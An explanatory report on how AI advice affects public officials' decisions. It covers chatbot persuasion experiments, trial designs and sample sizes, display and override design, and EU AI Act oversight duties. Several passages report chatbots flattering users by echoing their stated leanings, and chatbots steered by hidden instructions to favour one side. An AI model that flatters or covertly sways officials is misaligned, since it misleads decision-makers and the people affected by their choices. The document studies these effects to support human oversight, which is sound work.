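Participants rated the chatbot as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but the differences in donations were not statistically significant. The study's title makes the stronger claim that neither kind of advice changes behaviour. With about 140 people in each group, the data are compatible with talking to the chatbot, rather than to nobody, having any effect from a rise of about £1 to a fall of about £10, which is a third of the average donation.

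An unchanged average could also hide polarisation. If a flattering chatbot made generous people more generous and selfish people more selfish, the two effects could cancel out. The gap test would reveal this, but the participants without an adviser never stated a first preference, so they could not serve as a control group for it.

The study also shows that a chatbot's stated position is a poor predictor of its advice. When Maier and colleagues asked the model directly how it would divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 trials. In conversation, it recommended an average of £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. An agency that gives a chatbot a political questionnaire may therefore learn little about the advice the chatbot will give an official who has already expressed a view.

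### Why the results differ

Some of these studies found that chatbots changed people's choices substantially, and others found little or no effect. Much of the difference probably comes from whether the chatbot was instructed to take a side. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) directly compared chatbots with and without such instructions. They asked 1,523 Americans whether they supported or opposed proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes, usually after a three-minute conversation with a model whose political position on that topic the researchers had already measured.

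Instructing the model to argue for its side increased its effect on people's answers by 10.6 percentage points. Without instructions, conservative-leaning and liberal-leaning models did not detectably shift answers toward their own positions, and the data ruled out any shift as large as the minimum the researchers had set in advance as meaningful.

This fits the strong effects of Fisher and colleagues' biased chatbots, but officials may still get biased advice from ordinary products, because a supplier or a government department can add hidden instructions. Officials can also steer a chatbot without meaning to, as in Marsh's test, where emails from two politicians' offices led it to opposite assessments of the same evidence.

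The type of task also matters, because people have more to learn about covenant marriage or an unfamiliar investment than about gun control, on which many already have firm views. In Aldahoul and colleagues' experiment, people's views shifted less when the model argued against their own party, whereas Fisher and colleagues found clear shifts across party lines on obscure topics and an imaginary budget. The type of task may also explain the difference between Conlon and Schwardmann's result and the lack of convergence in DeliberationBench. Information can bring people together on a savings decision, but it may do less when they disagree about what government is for.

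The studies also compared the chatbots with different alternatives:

| Study | Chatbot's instructions | Compared with | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher and colleagues | Favour one party's side | A neutral chatbot | Both parties moved towards the bias |
| Aldahoul and colleagues | Argue a side, or none | A neutral chatbot or no conversation | A clear effect only with instructions |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Behave like an ordinary product | No conversation | Opposite sides moved closer |
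| Hewitt and colleagues | Act as a discussion partner | A conversation about travel | Average changes resembled those in polls |
| Maier and colleagues | Advise on a donation | No advice or human advice | No detectable change |

Comparing a biased chatbot with a neutral one isolates the effect of bias but misses any influence that all chatbots share. This may help to explain why Aldahoul and colleagues found no effect from ordinary models while Hewitt and colleagues did. If ordinary chatbots make much the same arguments whatever their measured politics, they will move people in similar directions, and comparing a conservative-leaning model with a liberal-leaning one will show no effect. Comparing chatbot users with people who had no conversation captures the shared influence, but also includes the effect of spending three more minutes on the question. Conlon and Schwardmann found no link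 between the length of a conversation and the change in the gap, which suggests that extra time was not the main cause.

### What is known about officials

The participants in all five studies were members of the public. Experiments with officials exist, but they mostly measure something other than political judgement.

The largest study is a trial with 1,559 judges in Pakistan. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Ash, Mehmood and Goessmann randomly assigned the judges to receive a specially built AI assistant with training in how to use it, AI with only generic training, or generic training alone. They conclude that generative AI can raise public-sector productivity, but that the gains may depend on training people to use it for the tasks it does well. Higher productivity matters to people waiting for a hearing, but it does not necessarily mean better decisions.

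Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a randomised trial of a chatbot that answers questions about American benefit programmes. The chatbot improved caseworkers' accuracy by an average of 40%, with the largest gains on the hardest cases. But questions about benefit rules have correct answers, so the trial provides little evidence about chatbot advice on whether those rules are fair.

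Studies of people who write policy are at an earlier stage. *Evaluating an AI Evidence Intermediary to Improve Research Use* (de Silva, 2026) is a registered trial with about 60 Sri Lankan officials who draft or review policy documents. Until September 2027, half will have access to an AI tool for searching government documents and evaluation reports. The main outcomes are the officials' self-reported attitudes to evidence and use of it, though the researchers also plan to examine policy documents. In Italy, *GenAI* asks policymakers which kinds of AI-assisted evidence summaries they would prefer. Their answers can show what they would use, but not whether it would improve their decisions.

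The effect on officials could be smaller or larger than on the public. A housing minister knows more about housing than Fisher and colleagues' participants did, so a selective account might mislead her less. But political experience doesn't reliably prevent errors of judgement. PoliSciData's *Politicians Not Immune* summarises experiments in which Belgian, Canadian and Israeli politicians were at least as prone as citizens to several common errors. Officials can also differ from the public unpredictably. For example, Dutch civil servants showed none of the selective adherence that appeared among citizens.

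### A trial with officials

A trial could apply all three tests to the same officials. Some questions would have answers that the researchers know but the officials probably don't, such as how a past reform affected missed court dates. Others would ask for a choice between policies, and some of those would come from a recent deliberative poll. For each question, officials would read a short briefing, state which way they lean, and then enter one of three groups:

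| Group | What happens before the final answer |
|---|---|
| Briefing only | Ten more minutes with the written briefing |
| Ordinary chatbot | Ten minutes with the briefing and a chatbot that has no instruction to take a side |
| Biased chatbot | The same, but with a hidden instruction to favour a side chosen at random |

Comparing the ordinary chatbot with the briefing, with equal time for both groups, would show whether the chatbot's advice improves on what officials already have. The biased chatbot would show how far a supplier or a careless prompt could sway officials. It would also show whether the tests can detect bad influence, since they would be of little use if the biased chatbot scored well. To avoid distorting real policy, the researchers should use closed or fictional decisions, tell officials in advance that some chatbots may be unreliable, and reveal the hidden instructions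 afterwards.

Officials should also write down the best objection to their final choice, and markers who don't know which group each official was in should grade it. An official who has changed her mind for good reasons should usually be able to explain what counts against her new view. A follow-up five weeks later would show whether the change of mind lasted.

The test conversations need to resemble real work. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, Zu (2026) examined 4.3 million public conversations with chatbots and found political content in 3.9% of them. Users mostly wanted information, drafts or help with documents, and only a small minority of the political conversations contained an explicit opinion. If officials use chatbots in the same way, an experiment that makes them tell the chatbot their political leaning will probably produce more flattery than they encounter at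 work. Researchers could instead record each official's leaning without showing it to the chatbot, and let officials write their own prompts.

### How many officials it would take

A change in a gap is hard to measure because it depends on four averages, one for each leaning with and without the chatbot, and each average has its own random error. If half the officials lean each way, the number needed in each group is:

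Officials per group = 8 × (2.8 / change to detect)²

The change is measured in standard deviations. The 2.8 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size at the usual 5% significance level. The 8 comes from adding the variances of the four averages. With n officials in a group, each average is taken over n/2 people and has a variance of 2/n, so the four add up to 8/n.

If each official made one decision, the trial would need 8 × (2.8 / 0.22)², or about 1,300, officials in each group to detect the change of 0.22 that Conlon and Schwardmann found. All three groups would need about 3,900 officials, more than many ministries employ. Detecting a change half as large would take four times as many.

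This estimate is slightly cautious, because answers vary less among people who lean the same way than across the whole sample. With the variation Conlon and Schwardmann observed, about 1,000 per group would probably be enough. But the number rises if most officials lean the same way. With an 80–20 split, the 8 in the formula becomes 12.5, and each group needs about 2,000.

The Sri Lankan trial, with 30 officials in each group, can detect a difference of 0.73 standard deviations between the groups' averages. A change in the gap between officials with opposite leanings would have to be about 1.4 standard deviations for the trial to detect it reliably, which is larger than the entire gap in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment.

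Asking each official for several decisions reduces the number of people needed. The saving depends on how similar one official's answers are to each other after allowing for their leanings. If r is that correlation and each official makes k decisions, a cautious estimate is:

Officials per group = 1,300 × (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

| Decisions per official | Officials per group if r = 0 | If r = 0.1 | If r = 0.3 |
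|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,300 | 1,300 | 1,300 |
| 4 | 320 | 420 | 620 |
| 10 | 130 | 250 | 480 |
| 20 | 65 | 190 | 430 |

When an official's answers are correlated, each extra decision adds less new information. If that correlation (r) is 0.3, asking each official to make 20 decisions instead of 10 only slightly reduces the number of officials needed. The decisions should also cover different policies, since ten questions about bail would mainly show how chatbots affect views on bail.

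Officials could also make some decisions with the chatbot and some without, so that the same people serve in every group. Conlon and Schwardmann did this and got about 5,000 decisions in each group from 1,510 people. An official's general tendency to give high or low ratings then affects every group alike. But an official may remember an argument from the chatbot and use it in a later decision that is supposed to be unaided, so related questions should not appear in the same session.

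The Pakistani trial suggests that a study could recruit enough participants. Its 1,559 judges would make three groups of about 520 each. A trial of that size could detect a change of 0.22 with three decisions per judge if r is 0.1, or seven if r is 0.3.

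## Designing the advice and the official's role

A trial can only test the version of the advice that already exists, so an agency must first decide what officials will see, when they will see it, and what they must do if they disagree. Researchers have tested some of these choices much more thoroughly than others.

### What to show

A recommendation is the quickest form of advice to use, and it can change decisions even when it adds no information, as Kentucky's did. The danger is a badly chosen cutoff, such as the one that made the PSA's recommendations harsher than the judge's decisions in Dane County.

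A score lets the official set the cutoff, but it can depend on arbitrary choices by the developer, such as which years of records to use. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such choices affect real admissions decisions at a selective American university. The researchers built two models to predict who would be admitted, one from a single year of past applications and the other from two. The models were about equally accurate, but they put 73% of the 19,545 new applicants in different tenths of the ranking. Admissions officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random, without knowing which model it came from. Since neither model was known to be worse, the researchers could vary the scores without deliberately giving anyone bad advice.

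Among applicants whose scores differed, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). Lee and colleagues conclude that the choice of model made little difference to decisions. However, only about 4% of these applicants were admitted when officers saw the lower score, and the data are compatible with an increase of about one percentage point, or roughly a quarter more admissions. An increase of that size would matter to the applicants. The experiment also can't show whether the officers ignored the score or sensibly treated it as approximate.

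The officers never saw that the models disagreed, so the experiment does not show whether displaying uncertainty helps. An agency could display a range, such as 4 to 7, to warn officials not to read much into a one-point difference. But an official inclined to selective adherence could pick the end of the range that suits her.

### Highlighting facts from the file

Another option is to highlight a few facts for the official instead of giving a score. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) models an algorithm that reads the whole file and shows a busy reader a limited number of facts. The reader guesses the rest before deciding. The display only copies from the file, so unlike a chatbot's summary it can't contain an invented fact, but it can still mislead by leaving facts out.

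The best choice of facts depends on how the reader interprets the display. A naive reader takes the facts at face value. A sophisticated reader knows the rule for choosing them and also learns from what the algorithm left out. The following example adapts one by Guo and Spiess. A family has 0 or 1 earlier reports to child protection, and the child has missed 0 or 9 days of school. All four combinations are equally common, and the caseworker has time for one fact. The algorithm adds the two numbers, then shows the earlier reports if the total is odd and the missed days if it is even:

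| Earlier reports | Days missed | What the caseworker sees | Naive guess about the other fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 days missed | 0.5 reports |
| 1 | 0 | 1 earlier report | 4.5 days |
| 0 | 9 | 0 earlier reports | 4.5 days |
| 1 | 9 | 9 days missed | 0.5 reports |

A sophisticated caseworker can always work out both facts. If she sees "1 earlier report", she knows that the total is odd, so the child has missed no school. A naive caseworker who sees the same message guesses 4.5 days, and her average squared error across the four cases is 10.25. If the algorithm always showed her the missed days instead, her average squared error would be 0.25. The display that works perfectly for the sophisticated caseworker gives the naive one 41 times as much error as this simpler display.

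A milder version of this problem is more realistic. Suppose a display mentions a claimant's criminal record only when there is one. A caseworker who knows this will correctly infer that a claimant has no record when none is mentioned, while a new colleague may assume an average risk. Guo and Spiess recommend designing for naive readers, like the new colleague, because sophisticated readers never do worse than naive ones with the same display, and finding the best display for sophisticated readers can be computationally intractable.

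One simulation tested simple highlighting rules on data from 1,521 homes in the Minneapolis area. A simulated reader guessed each home's value and other features, and the error was scaled so that seeing nothing scored 1. Showing the same ten facts for every home reduced the error to 0.39. Choosing ten facts separately for each home reduced it to 0.16, which was lower than the error from showing all 43 facts (0.24).

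Showing ten facts can lead to better guesses than showing 43 because some true facts mislead a naive reader. A large house may be cheap for its size, for example, and mentioning the size would push the guess too high. But the simulated algorithm had each home's actual value when it chose the facts. A child protection agency doesn't know how a case will end, so its algorithm would have to rely on a prediction. It might then leave out the facts that contradict the prediction, which would make the display a hidden recommendation. No people took part in the simulation, so an agency should at least keep the full file one click away and test the display on its own staff.

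### Offering a shorter list

Software can also remove the lowest-scoring options and leave the official to choose among the rest. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) tested this with 1,600 people who played a game about fighting a forest fire. At each step, an AI scored every burning square, and the player chose one to put out from those with scores close enough to the best.

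The researchers varied how close a score had to be. At the best setting, players did 29.65% better than people without help, on a measure based on how much forest caught fire. They also did 2.31% better than the AI alone, so the combination achieved synergy even though the AI was much better at the game than unaided people. The players did not have to judge when to trust the AI, a skill that officials in many other studies seem to lack.

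The approach fails when the AI leaves the right option off the list. A player who noticed something the AI had missed could not act on it if the AI had ruled out that square. In the game, players lost a few trees this way, but a caseworker in the same position might be unable to help a child. An agency could let officials restore the options the AI ruled out, but the experiment did not test this, and some officials might restore them every time. The researchers describe the task as a toy, and they needed thousands of games to find the best setting. Few public agencies get such quick and complete feedback.

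### Before or after a first judgement

An official who sees the advice first may anchor on it, meaning she starts from it and adjusts too little. Lee and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which people under time pressure did this. If she records her own judgement first, she may anchor on that instead.

Suppose a caseworker reads a file and estimates a 20% risk, while the software estimates 60%. She ends at 50% if she starts from the software's figure and moves a quarter of the way towards her own, but at 30% if she starts from her own and moves the same fraction towards the software's. An agency whose software is much more accurate than its staff may do better showing the advice first, while one whose staff hold important information the software lacks has more reason to ask for their judgement first.

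Recording a first judgement makes the caseworker read the file before seeing the software's advice, but if this step takes three minutes per case, it will add 1,000 hours of work over 20,000 cases. Busy staff may also start entering whatever they expect the software to recommend.

The clearest advantage of recording the official's first judgement is that auditors can tell whether the advice changed a particular decision, which they cannot do otherwise. A sensible compromise is to ask for a first judgement in a random tenth of cases, which would take 100 hours instead of 1,000, and to show the advice first in the rest. The trials in Dane County and Colorado did not compare the two orders, so an agency should test whichever it chooses.

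### Explanations and training

Explanations can make advice more persuasive without making people better at judging it. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues gave people advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, right or wrong, and did not improve their results compared with advice alone.

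The earlier count of 1,000 decisions shows how this can happen. Only the algorithm was right in 120 of those cases, and only the judge in 80. Suppose an explanation raises the judge's acceptance rate by 15 percentage points when the advice is correct and by 25 points when it is incorrect. She gains 18 correct decisions and loses 20. She may find the software more convincing, but she makes two more mistakes than before.

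Other results fit this caution. Extra detail made Israeli personnel more willing to approve strikes, while explanations did not change Dutch police officers' trust. In the re-analysis by Berger and colleagues, explanations were associated with better results only when combined with feedback.

A plain list of the facts the software uses is probably more useful than an account of how it reaches its advice. Guo and Spiess cite Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025), who found that showing people which facts an algorithm uses helped them combine its advice with their own information. If a child protection worker knows that the score includes the family's past cases but not the new report, she can treat the report as additional evidence and avoid counting the past cases twice.

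Training should give staff practice with both good and bad advice. An agency could run a drill on closed files, include some wrong scores, and tell staff after each file whether they were right. A lecture on automation bias is cheaper, but staff who can define the term may still approve a wrong recommendation when they are tired. The agency can check whether the training worked by comparing how often staff accept good and bad advice before and after it.

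### Rules for overrides

Many agencies ask for a written reason when an official departs from a recommendation. These reasons can reveal information that only the official has and that the software should take into account, but the requirement also makes agreeing easier than disagreeing. Kentucky's judges could satisfy the rule with two words, which took little effort but gave reviewers almost no information. An agency could reduce the pressure to agree by also asking for reasons in a random sample of cases where the official followed the advice.

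Reviewers should look at who benefits from overrides as well as how many there are. According to Lee and colleagues' summary of an earlier paper by Albright, Kentucky judges overrode the lenient default to impose harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants. A reason such as "flight risk" would look acceptable in each file, so the pattern appears only when someone compares the files.

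A second review helps most if the reviewer decides independently, so they should not see the first decision before making their own. Requiring approval only for overrides slows down good departures from the advice and leaves mistaken agreement unchecked. Allegheny County's screeners did override faulty scores under such a rule, but some of their colleagues may have decided that seeking approval was not worth the trouble.

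Feedback on results can teach officials which of their overrides were good, but incomplete feedback can mislead them. A judge who hears only about released defendants learns which releases went badly but not which detentions were unnecessary, so she may become stricter without becoming more accurate. Where an agency can find out the truth about a sample of the cases missing from the feedback, it should add them.

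Officials may also follow advice because it protects them from blame. A manager can weaken this motive by judging each decision on what the official could have known at the time, and by treating careless agreement with the advice as seriously as a careless override. But managers can't easily promise that officials will be protected from outside blame, since they don't control newspapers or elections.

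### The duty of human oversight in European law

The EU's AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence, will make some of these choices a legal matter. It applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems, including many used in public benefits, policing and the courts. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, suppliers must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

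- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system safely

A shortlist that an official could never reopen might therefore be hard to reconcile with the law. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But EU or national law can exempt police, border control and asylum authorities from this requirement as disproportionate, so it may not cover some of the cases where a wrong match does the most harm.

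The agency that uses the system has duties too. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as benefits and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems in use before those dates are generally covered only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The duties were postponed partly because the technical standards were late. According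 to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems had come out by then.

The article requires a supplier only to enable people to remain aware of automation bias. It does not require anyone to measure whether they accept too much bad advice. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law, by focusing on suppliers, does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, an on-screen warning will do little for a caseworker whose manager allows her two minutes per file.

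### Ben Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green examined 41 policies of this kind and concluded that people are generally unable to perform the required oversight. An agency can then use the presence of a human to justify a faulty tool, and the official takes the blame for errors she had little chance of catching.

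Several experiments support him. Lee and colleagues describe one by Sele and Chugunova (2024), in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate. They also cite a laboratory study by Green and Chen (2021), in which risk scores changed how much weight people gave to risk relative to other aims. A judge affected this way might predict more accurately but make a decision that fits the law's purposes less well. In the IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, economics researcher Johannes Walter said that too many people see human oversight as "a panacea".

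Green proposes institutional oversight instead, in two stages. First, the agency must justify using an algorithm for the decision and produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. Second, the public, or a body that answers to it, must review and approve the agency's case before the agency can adopt the algorithm. This shifts the burden of proof from the official who has to catch each error to the agency that wants to use the algorithm.

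Officials do sometimes correct an algorithm. Lee and colleagues cite a study by Cheng and colleagues (2022) in which screeners in Allegheny County narrowed the racial gap in investigations from 20% under the algorithm alone to 9%. They also describe a randomised trial of college advising in which an estimated two-thirds of advisers' interventions plausibly relied on information the algorithm lacked. These workers had other evidence to consult and the authority to act on it, so the results do not show that oversight works when an official has only the score. Lee and colleagues also warn against treating their own result as a general endorsement of keeping a human in the loop.

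Institutional review also probably can't replace case-by-case judgement. People at a public hearing can establish that a tool is accurate on average, but they can't catch a later case in which the file belongs to a different person with the same name. Review also takes time, and a supplier may change its model after approval. These are reasons to keep officials involved and to repeat the review, not to skip it. Green's demand for evidence seems right even if one rejects his view of officials. A policy that merely states that "a human makes the final decision" doesn't meet that demand, but a trial like Colorado's would provide much of the evidence.

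### A plan for one benefits agency

An imaginary European agency handles 20,000 benefit claims a year. A caseworker reads each claim and either pays it or holds it for a full check. A needless hold delays a family's money, and a missed error can leave the family with a debt to repay. After a public consultation, the agency's board decides to give the two mistakes equal weight.

**The silent trial.** For three months, the software scores 5,000 claims but shows the caseworkers nothing. The agency sets the cutoff so that the software would hold as many claims as the caseworkers do. It then checks every claim that only the software would have held, and a random 300 of those that neither would have held. These checks happen after payment, so nobody has to wait longer for money. The results are:

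| Who would hold the claim | Claims | Claims with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 200 | 120 |
| Caseworker only | 300 | 90 |
| Software only | 300 | 120 |
| Neither | 4,200 | 168 (estimated from 12 in the sample of 300) |

The caseworkers make 290 needless holds and miss 288 errors, so they are wrong in 11.6% of cases. The software would be wrong in 10.4%. Someone who always chose correctly between them when they disagreed would be wrong in only 5.0%, so there is considerable room for synergy. If the software's extra holds had rarely contained errors, or had fallen mostly on blameless families from one ethnic group, the agency would have stopped here.

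In the randomised rollout, caseworkers first practise on closed files, some of which have wrong scores. The agency then randomly divides the next 12,000 claims into three groups of 4,000. In one group the caseworker sees no score, in another she sees it from the start, and in the third she sees it only after recording a first decision. The display also lists the facts behind the score. Anyone who claims again stays in the same group.

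Comparing the groups requires no further checks on paid claims, because the unknown share of claims with errors cancels out, as it did in Dane County:

Change in total error = 2 × change in needless holds − change in all holds

If caseworkers with the score still hold 10% of claims, but needless holds fall from 5.8% of claims to 4.8%, they also catch another 1% of claims that should be held. Total error therefore falls by two percentage points, to 9.6%. That would be synergy, since the software alone is wrong in 10.4% of cases. With 4,000 claims in each group, the trial has about an 80% chance of detecting a change of this size. Caseworkers may learn from the scores and apply what they learn to claims without scores, so the agency also compares the no-score group with the silent trial.

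**The rule for stopping.** The agency publishes the rule before the rollout begins, so that nobody can adjust it to suit the results:

1. Halfway through, with 2,000 claims in each group, the agency withdraws either display if total error is at least two points higher than without the score. If a display really made no difference, this would happen by chance only about 2% of the time.
2. At the end, it keeps a display only if total error is at least 1.4 points lower than without the score. Otherwise it switches the software off, even if the staff like it.
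3. It suspends the software at once if the scores malfunction or needless holds rise sharply for one group of claimants.
4. If the supplier changes the model, the agency goes back to the silent trial.

A display that passes could still lose its effect, as the one in the western American county did. The agency therefore keeps hiding the score in a random tenth of claims, or about 2,000 a year, enough to reliably detect a difference of about two points. It can use the same records to look for a rule about when to show the score, provided it tests the rule on later claims. Permission to use the software expires after a year, and the board renews it only if claims with the score still have fewer errors than claims without it.
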